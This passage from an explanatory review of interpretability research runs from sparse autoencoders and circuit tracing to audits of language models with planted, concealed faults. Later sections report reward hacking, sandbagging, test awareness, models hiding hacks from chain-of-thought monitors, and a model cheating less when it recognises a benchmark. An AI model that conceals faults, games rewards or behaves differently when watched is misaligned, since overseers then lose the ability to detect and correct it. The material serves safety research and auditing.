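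Still, the result is a reason to be careful about calling a network's concepts alien, because the same weights looked disorganised until someone tried the right order. Some of the dimensions that raters couldn't interpret in Mahner and colleagues' vision models might also make sense if rearranged, although nobody has a theory of photographs that would suggest how to do it.

Even for addition, researchers kept revising their explanation. Later work found networks that seemed to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

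The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group, and only one number is in both groups. Since 113 is prime, its clock can't be divided into smaller ones this way. But frequency 14 barely distinguishes answers that are 8 apart, such as 9, 17 and 25, so its neurons respond to them as an approximate group. Other frequencies form different groups, and the right answer is the one they have in common. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their trained networks follow that pattern.

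So whether two networks share a concept can depend on how abstractly someone describes it. Networks that differ neuron by neuron may carry out the same general procedure. This mostly helps auditors, since one explanation could cover many networks. But several research groups needed more than two years to reach this explanation, even though the task was one of the simplest anyone has studied and they knew the correct output for every input.

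### New words for machine concepts

People who learn an unfamiliar concept usually need a word for it. Hewitt and colleagues propose giving a language model new words that stand for its own concepts. Developers add a word to the model's vocabulary and train only the vector for that word, using examples of the behaviour it should refer to. In the paper's demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of a model's answers and another made them more varied.

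Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues extended this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) by asking models to explain the new words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations did, but the models also produced what the paper calls machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that had the same effect as the new word although people would see no connection between them.

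That result complicates efforts to build a shared vocabulary. A word that reliably changes a model's behaviour gives people control, but they don't understand the concept unless they can tell when it applies. Even if the chess concept had a name, players would still need the puzzles to learn it.

Researchers can also check unfamiliar concepts in models of biological data, because a feature that tracks something real should lead to predictions that a laboratory can test. In *InterPLM* (2025), Simon and Zou used sparse autoencoders on a model of protein sequences and found features that matched known structures such as binding sites. Some features also responded to proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, suggesting that the database was incomplete. These features extended a familiar concept to new proteins. A feature that matched no known label would be harder to interpret,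 but biologists could look for what the proteins that activate it have in common.

### Understanding the answer or understanding the machine

People can understand what a machine produced without understanding how the machine represents it. A grandmaster who plays through AlphaZero's continuation can see why the sacrifice works and check the alternatives without knowing what the vector in layer 19 means. The separation is even cleaner in mathematics, where a person can verify a machine's proof line by line, then shorten and rearrange it until the main idea is clear. People can use the resulting concept, but the network may have found the proof in some other way, so the tidied version is not evidence about its internal representations.

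For many purposes, people need only the right answer. A chess player wants good moves and a mathematician wants a correct proof, and both can check what they get. But an auditor often has to predict what a system will do in a new case, and a good explanation of its past outputs may not be enough for that. The Go players in the previous section understood each of KataGo's ordinary moves well enough, but that understanding did not help them predict how it would treat a ring of stones.

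The AlphaZero study comes closer than most to what an auditor needs, because the grandmasters had to predict AlphaZero's choices in new positions. But they could also find the right move by calculating well, without learning how AlphaZero chooses. Researchers could test for this by suppressing the concept's direction in the network and letting it choose again. If the trained players could predict in which positions its move would change, they would have learned something about AlphaZero as well as about chess.

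## How much of a language model can be stated in human concepts?

Researchers have worked out how a small network adds, and grandmasters have partly learned a few of AlphaZero's concepts. Neither result shows how much of a large language model people could describe. Individual neurons are a poor starting point for such a description because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron helps represent several.

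### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It takes a model's activations at one layer, $x$, works out how strongly each of a long list of features is present, and rebuilds the activations from those features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two steps as

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

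Training sets the two matrices $W$ and the two vectors of constants $b$. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values, and $f$ has one entry per feature, nearly all of them zero for any given word. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that stands for one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. $S(f)$ is often the sum of the entries of $f$. A newer design, TopK, keeps only the $k$ strongest features instead.

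Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of this loss with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents "blue" along one direction and "square" along another, so that a blue square gives the activations (1, 1). A small autoencoder with the features (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for square rebuilds these activations exactly, with both features at strength 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is $0.1\times(1+1)=0.2$. A larger autoencoder can also have a "blue square" feature, (0.71, 0.71). At strength 1.41, this feature rebuilds the activations on its own, and the loss is only 0.14. Training therefore favours the compound feature, although the model represents colour and shape separately. The loss is lowest when the compound feature's strength is 1.36, slightly too weak to rebuild the activations exactly, so the penalty itself causes a small reconstruction error.

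The features come without names, so researchers collect the passages in which a feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Since there may be tens of thousands of features, researchers usually have a language model do this and propose a label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that score a label by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In one test, a language model reads the label and a mixture of passages, and has to pick out the passages in which the feature is active. In another, some words in each passage are marked, and the model has to judge whether they are the words that activate the feature.

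### The case for legibility

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to extract 30 million features from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Many of these features had meanings that people could name, from particular words to plans and steps in reasoning.

Some features represented concepts that were not in the prompt. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active, and the model suggested disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The features therefore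 matched a medical concept and influenced the answer.

Other features responded to the same idea in several languages, and these were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, although the comparison covers only two models.

There is some evidence that different models have the same features, in which case labels found for one model could help people interpret another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that identified corresponding features in language models with different architectures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models all represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining positions on the helix,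 much as the small network in the previous section added angles. So models can share a representation that people don't use, though in this case people were able to work out what it was.

### Different runs produce different lists

An inventory of a model's concepts should not depend on chance, but the features that sparse autoencoders find depend partly on their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only those weights. They paired features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per run, only 30 percent were shared. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42 percent were shared, and even with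 nine runs, about 35 percent of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others. The shared percentage was lower when autoencoders had more features.

The features missing from a run often made sense, so a single run leaves out some concepts that people could have named. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in another run responded to letters inside longer words.

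This also affects comparisons between models. If a feature of one model has no counterpart in another, the models may differ, or the two autoencoders may have produced different lists of features. Researchers can't tell which until they know how well two autoencoder runs on the same model agree.

By 2026 the problem looked less serious. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that on average a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Removing the features that rarely reappeared did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, and 39 percent of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

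Much of the remaining disagreement between runs seems to be about which axes to use. Suppose one run finds three features in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No feature in one run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the runs share no features, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs lie in largely the same subspaces. But their main experiments used shorter feature lists than Paulo and Belrose did, so the lists for large models may vary more.

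### No list is final

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had missed that information altogether. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

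A feature that can be divided into parts can still be legible, since people's own concepts can be divided too. "Einstein" is a good concept even though someone could spell out its parts. But the result does rule out a simple answer to how much of a model is legible. If one autoencoder has a single feature for Einstein and another has five features for the parts, any percentage of legible features depends on which autoencoder the researchers used.

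A list of features can also rebuild activations without containing the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (*Sanity Checks*, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9 percent of those features.

A feature can get a good label even when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of trained language models with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features' labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. A random network still passes on some information about which word it received, so a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to label. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

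In trained models, features in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still responded to only one word or a few. The scores don't reflect this difference, so a high average score isn't evidence that researchers have found what a model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network.

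### Features and practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help detect users who wanted to do harm. They compared these features with ordinary linear probes, including on new kinds of prompts. The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. No single feature could separate the harmful and harmless training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

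These results led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority and to doubt whether a model has one true set of concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study from the same year with two of the same authors, also found that adding autoencoders to simpler methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind went further when it changed direction in December 2025.

The linear probe found a direction that tracked harmful intent very well, so people could detect the concept even though the autoencoder had no single feature for it. The autoencoder's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the concept. Smith and colleagues allow that the model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the probe was combining many others. Either way, a list of features can underestimate how much of a model people can describe.

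Averaging label scores over randomly chosen features can also overestimate how much of a model can be stated in human concepts. Smith and colleagues point out that this average gives too little weight to features that are active often. Suppose 99 features have clear meanings but are each active on one word in 1,000, while another feature has no clear meaning and is active on every second word. Then 99 percent of the features have clear meanings, but the one that doesn't accounts for over 80 percent of the occasions on which a feature is active.

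### Tracing how a model adds

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues' method, called circuit tracing, tries to recover the steps:

1. Build a replacement model, in which labelled features do the work of the original's neurons.
2. Add a correction for each prompt, called an error node, wherever the replacement's activations differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret these corrections.
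3. Draw a graph of which features influenced which others, and remove the weak connections.
4. Suppress or swap features in the original model to check that its answer changes as the graph predicts.

For "36+59", the graph showed two calculations running side by side. One estimated from the numbers' approximate sizes that the answer was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

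According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate training text in which people describe their own methods. A fluent explanation in familiar terms is therefore poor evidence that a model calculates in those terms.

People can still state each part of the real method, and the same features are also active in unexpected contexts. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The model had apparently learned to work out the year from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

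Circuit tracing doesn't always work this well. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is their judgement about prompts, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the model can be understood, or that the rest never will be.

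### Describing activations in prose

Features and graphs still need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves". Newer methods train a language model to turn activations directly into sentences.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about the original models' activations. They inserted the activations into a copy's input in place of some words, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?". The training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words before or after the activations. The trained copies could then answer questions unlike those in their training.

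*Building Better Activation Oracles* (*Better Oracles*, 2026) notes that oracles are hard to evaluate because they could reconstruct the text that the model was reading and answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used models that had learned facts about 100 invented people, and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Asked about details such as favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without the training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles recovered some information that wasn't in the text, but they were usually wrong and had not learned to express uncertainty.

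Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor, $R$, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

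$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

Reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activations. The systems Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This doesn't directly answer how much of a model can be stated in words, because variance, like CKA, doesn't measure importance. The descriptions also don't have to be true.

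### Checking whether a description is true

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. If a verbaliser always wrote "cookery" for text about dogs and "sailing" for text about tax, the reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activations well, even though every description would be false.

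*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this in a small model. The verbaliser and reconstructor normally begin by learning from another language model's summaries of texts, but the experimenters had that model write false statements instead. After the full training, 99.3 percent of the system's claims were implausible, yet it explained 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for a system that started from the usual summaries. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to recover much of the activation vector.

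Systems trained in the normal way also make many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the text contradicted or failed to support over 75 percent of the claims made by each of the four systems Anthropic had released for open models. When the researchers trained their own systems, false claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

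The same descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. For example, a description might get a person's name wrong but correctly indicate that the text was about to give a real name. Lek and colleagues also tried a different training signal, which rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations. This signal kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in false claims, but it doesn't require the claims to be true.

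Researchers have several ways to check a description:

- **Compare it with the text.** In Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about general themes were plausible, compared with 24 percent of claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were also more likely to be true.
- **Reword it.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled, paraphrased and translated descriptions into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. This counts against a code hidden in the wording. It wouldn't detect the cookery code, because a false statement is still false in French.
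- **Change it and watch the model.** Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.
- **Inspect an intermediate text.** Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, first reconstruct the text behind an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about it. People can read the reconstruction and see what the answer rests on.

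Intervening on the model is the strongest of these checks, because the others mostly test claims about the text, while an overseer usually wants to know what the model is doing with the text. A description can be wrong about one and right about the other. In the rhyming example, the descriptions included lines that weren't in the poem but were apparently right about the plan to rhyme with "rabbit".

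### Why part of a model stays illegible

All of these methods leave a remainder that nobody can interpret: error nodes, features without a good label, or variance that a description doesn't explain. This remainder has at least three possible causes, which call for different responses, so its size doesn't necessarily measure how alien the model is.

| Cause | Another run or a better tool | Removing it from the model | People who study examples |
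|---|---|---|---|
| A poor tool | Finds something clearer | May change behaviour | Understand it once the tool separates it properly |
| Noise | Finds nothing consistent | Changes little | Find no pattern |
| A concept people lack | Finds it again | Changes behaviour | Learn it slowly, or not at all |

There is good evidence that poor tools account for some of it. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes detected harmful intent in new prompts less well than probes trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some information about a concept that people already have. An autoencoder also describes everything as a sum of separate directions, which doesn't suit every concept. For instance, some models represent the days of the week in a circle, and Paulo and Belrose suggest that different training runs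 may divide such shapes differently.

Showing that a feature is noise is harder. Gerasimov and colleagues' results show that a feature that never reappears may still belong to a subspace that reappears every time. Researchers should therefore check whether the subspace recurs, and whether removing it affects the model, before dismissing the feature as noise.

None of these studies identifies a clear case of a concept that people can't learn. The number helix might have looked like one until researchers recognised the trigonometry. The machine-only synonyms that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues found are a candidate, because they reliably change a model's behaviour for no reason that people can see.

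But the usual methods would probably miss such a concept. Labelling describes features in ordinary language, so a feature with no suitable description gets a low score. A verbaliser is worse, because it produces a fluent paragraph for any activation, even when no suitable words exist. A better search would start with features that recur across runs and affect behaviour but have poor labels. People could then study examples of each feature and try to predict new cases, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

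## Have human concepts been enough to audit models?

Auditors can find something wrong with a model without a full account of it. To test how much they can find using familiar concepts, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran a contest of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting a high score from the training process in ways its designers didn't intend. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

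That test covered only one model with one fault. When a team succeeds with several methods available, the result doesn't show how much interpretability adds to questioning the model or searching its training data. People also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

In a different contest, Taylor and colleagues used models that were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on tests. Auditors who could only prompt the models and read their replies couldn't identify the sandbagging ones, which suggests that questioning has limits.

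### Fourteen faults in 56 models

AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users, opposing AI regulation, hard-coding the answers to programming tests and being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to show each behaviour. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to teach the model to hide it, which gave $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

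The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about tests that had supposedly found the behaviour. At this stage the models often confessed when asked. The researchers collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. A stricter variant also penalised the original confessions.

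The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always talk to the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the fault, and another model judged whether any was right. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

Three of the tools change how the agent samples text from the target. Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's reply. User sampling, which Marks and colleagues introduced, makes the target write the user's next message, where it may mention things it has learned to leave out of its own replies. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. In the assisted versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the tool and runs them all.

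| Tool, in addition to conversation | Audits that found the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Ten guesses is generous, because most people would list flattery as a possible fault before the audit began. Even so, the best tool missed the fault in more than 40 percent of runs.

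### Did inside access beat plain questioning?

Five of the tools read or changed the target model's activations, including sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change what the model writes.

These tools helped with the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. Their average success rate there was 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for conversation alone. Steering towards honesty scored 11 points below conversation alone, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. The other four tools averaged about 51 percent.

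But assisted text completion found the fault in 86.6 percent of audits of the same models. Part of its advantage may come from how these faults were introduced, since a model trained on documents about itself is likely to reproduce them when asked to continue a document.

The benefit of inside access disappeared on harder targets. The five tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training. On models with the stricter training against confession, the tools did worse on average than conversation alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. In this last group, the agent found the fault in only 22.2 percent of audits across all tools, and no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

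In this benchmark, access to the model's internals sometimes beat plain questioning, but well-organised questioning beat both. The result reflects the auditor as much as the tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect assistance to matter less as agents improve, and much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 already exist.

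Results for individual faults show more clearly what the internal tools contributed. In one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the fault in one run out of 16 by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder had turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. None of the internal tools helped the agent find another fault, which was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Assisted user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, because the target model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

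Even with a good clue, the agent sometimes missed the fault. For the model that hard-coded answers to tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. That feature is closely related to the fault, and both have names that any programmer would understand. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the hard-coding.

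### Every planted fault had a name

Each fault in AuditBench began as a written description. The researchers used descriptions to generate the training conversations and documents, and the judge compared the agent's guesses with a description. The benchmark therefore couldn't include a fault that nobody could put into words, and an agent that discovered one couldn't have described it in any of its ten guesses.

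The tools also depend on words. Activation oracles answer in ordinary language. The autoencoder produced too much output for an agent to read, so Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model check whether the features active at each word had a common theme, and they discarded the places where it found none. They thought these places were probably noise, which is reasonable when the fault is flattery. But the filter would also discard traces of a fault if the language model could not find a common theme in them.

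The planted faults were probably also easier to find because they came from narrow extra training, which Sheshadri and colleagues note changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Minder and colleagues (2025) used this by giving an agent a model's activations from before and after such training. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A fault that developed gradually during the main training might leave no such trace, and auditors would have no clean earlier version of the model to compare it with.

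Success in these contests is therefore good evidence that auditors can find faults people can name, but little evidence that they can find others. A defender of current audits could reply that people can usually name the harm itself. They know what a leaked password is, for example, whatever concepts led the model to leak it. This reply is strong when the harm shows up during the audit, but weaker when the model misbehaves only under a condition that people can't recognise. Suppose a model adds security holes to its code whenever the request has some statistical property that no reader would notice. An auditor might see one such hole in a thousand programs, take it for an ordinary mistake and be unable to predict when the next will appear.

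### What a fair test would plant

A fairer test would plant a familiar harm with an unfamiliar trigger. Researchers could choose a feature of another network that people can't label, but that recurs across training runs and affects that network's behaviour. They would then train the target model to insert a security hole whenever that feature is active in the other network. This seems possible, since networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled photographs learned patterns that people couldn't see.

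Models with a trigger that people can't name would need to be compared with models that do the same harm in response to a trigger people can name, such as requests about banking. Both triggers would have to occur equally often. If auditors found 60 percent of the nameable triggers and 10 percent of the unnameable ones, the difference would show how much the audit depends on human vocabulary. Researchers would also have to check that the models with an unnameable trigger hadn't learned a rough, nameable substitute for it.

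Scoring would have to change, because a judge can't compare an auditor's guess with a description that doesn't exist. The judge could instead score auditors on whether they can predict which new requests will trigger the harm, or remove the harm without damaging anything else. The prediction test is close to the one the four grandmasters took with AlphaZero's moves.

The test should also include sound models. Every AuditBench target had a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that always reports something suspicious. But false alarms matter in practice. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and an audit flags 90 percent of faulty models and 20 percent of sound ones. Out of 100 models, it would flag an average of 4.5 faulty ones and 19 sound ones, so fewer than one in five flagged models would be faulty.

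Even an unnamed trigger would be a fault that somebody designed. A more natural test would train a model on a flawed scoring rule and let it find its own way to exploit the flaw. Researchers would know something was wrong, because the score would rise while an independent measure of quality fell, but they wouldn't know in advance what the model had learned to do.

### Audits before release

Developers have also audited models before releasing them, and in these audits nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Later that year, researchers auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its internal representations to suppress its awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour reappeared.

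Subtracting a direction can disturb other things in the model and may leave some of the awareness in place, so the rate they found, about 8 percent, isn't an estimate of how the model behaves in use.

Test awareness was still a problem for auditors in 2026. Anthropic shared its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened it.

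Internal signals can also reveal cheating. The interpretability company Goodfire found that a distinct signal accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that detect the signal quickly enough to monitor models as they work. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), this makes detection practical at scale. Reward hacking suits this method because people can describe it and collect examples for training a probe.

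Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of how a developer tries to account for faults that nobody has found. It argues that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way these particular models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Misalignment produced deliberately is informative about misalignment that arises naturally only if the two are similar. The report also lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

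Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

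The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions. They reasoned that if a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that protection weakens as models become more capable, and safety then has to depend on the audit. They didn't think the audit was ready for that.

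Auditing models is difficult partly because nobody agrees on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

### When written reasoning stops matching behaviour

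A model's chain of thought is the easiest part of its workings to audit, because it is already in human language. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can make it less useful for auditing. In a small training run that produced no released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its actions.

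*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Counting only the hacks the model wrote about would have shown a slight improvement even though the total got worse, and counting hacking words would have shown a large improvement.

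A simple example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt at a task scores 0.6 on average, a successful hack scores 1, and mentioning a hack lowers the score by 0.5.

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.6 |
| Hacks and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Hacks without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty does make honesty more rewarding than an open hack. But a silent hack is more rewarding than either, and the model can switch to one by changing only what it writes. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is Google's evidence that the penalty was responsible. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

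Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves with better text prediction and some changes in architecture. The second is controlling what the reasoning says, which can improve with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text that other models wrote. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they suggest the same trend, and Pachocki expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

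Developers can miss such a change if they aren't measuring it. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend from the institute's own pre-release tests, which found that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

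None of this requires unfamiliar concepts, so even an auditor who understands every word needs evidence that the words match what the model does.

### Behavioural tests

Overseers can watch what a model does instead of depending on its words or concepts. They still need to recognise a bad result, but not the concept that led to it.

The obvious weakness is that a model may behave differently in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two versions of Claude Fable on a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the difference is real, a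 developer whose tests are easy to recognise would see about a fifth of the cheating that happens elsewhere.

A model's reasoning can also take into account what an observer can see. In examples that OpenAI published, a model had instructions not to use code for a calculation. In its reasoning, it considered using code anyway, noted that this would be visible, and decided to follow the instructions. It behaved correctly, but for a reason that wouldn't apply if nobody could see what it did.

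Behavioural tests also provide little evidence about rare faults. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, we can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases of the same kind. That still allows for almost 10,000 failures in ten million uses, and the tests give no such assurance about other kinds of cases.

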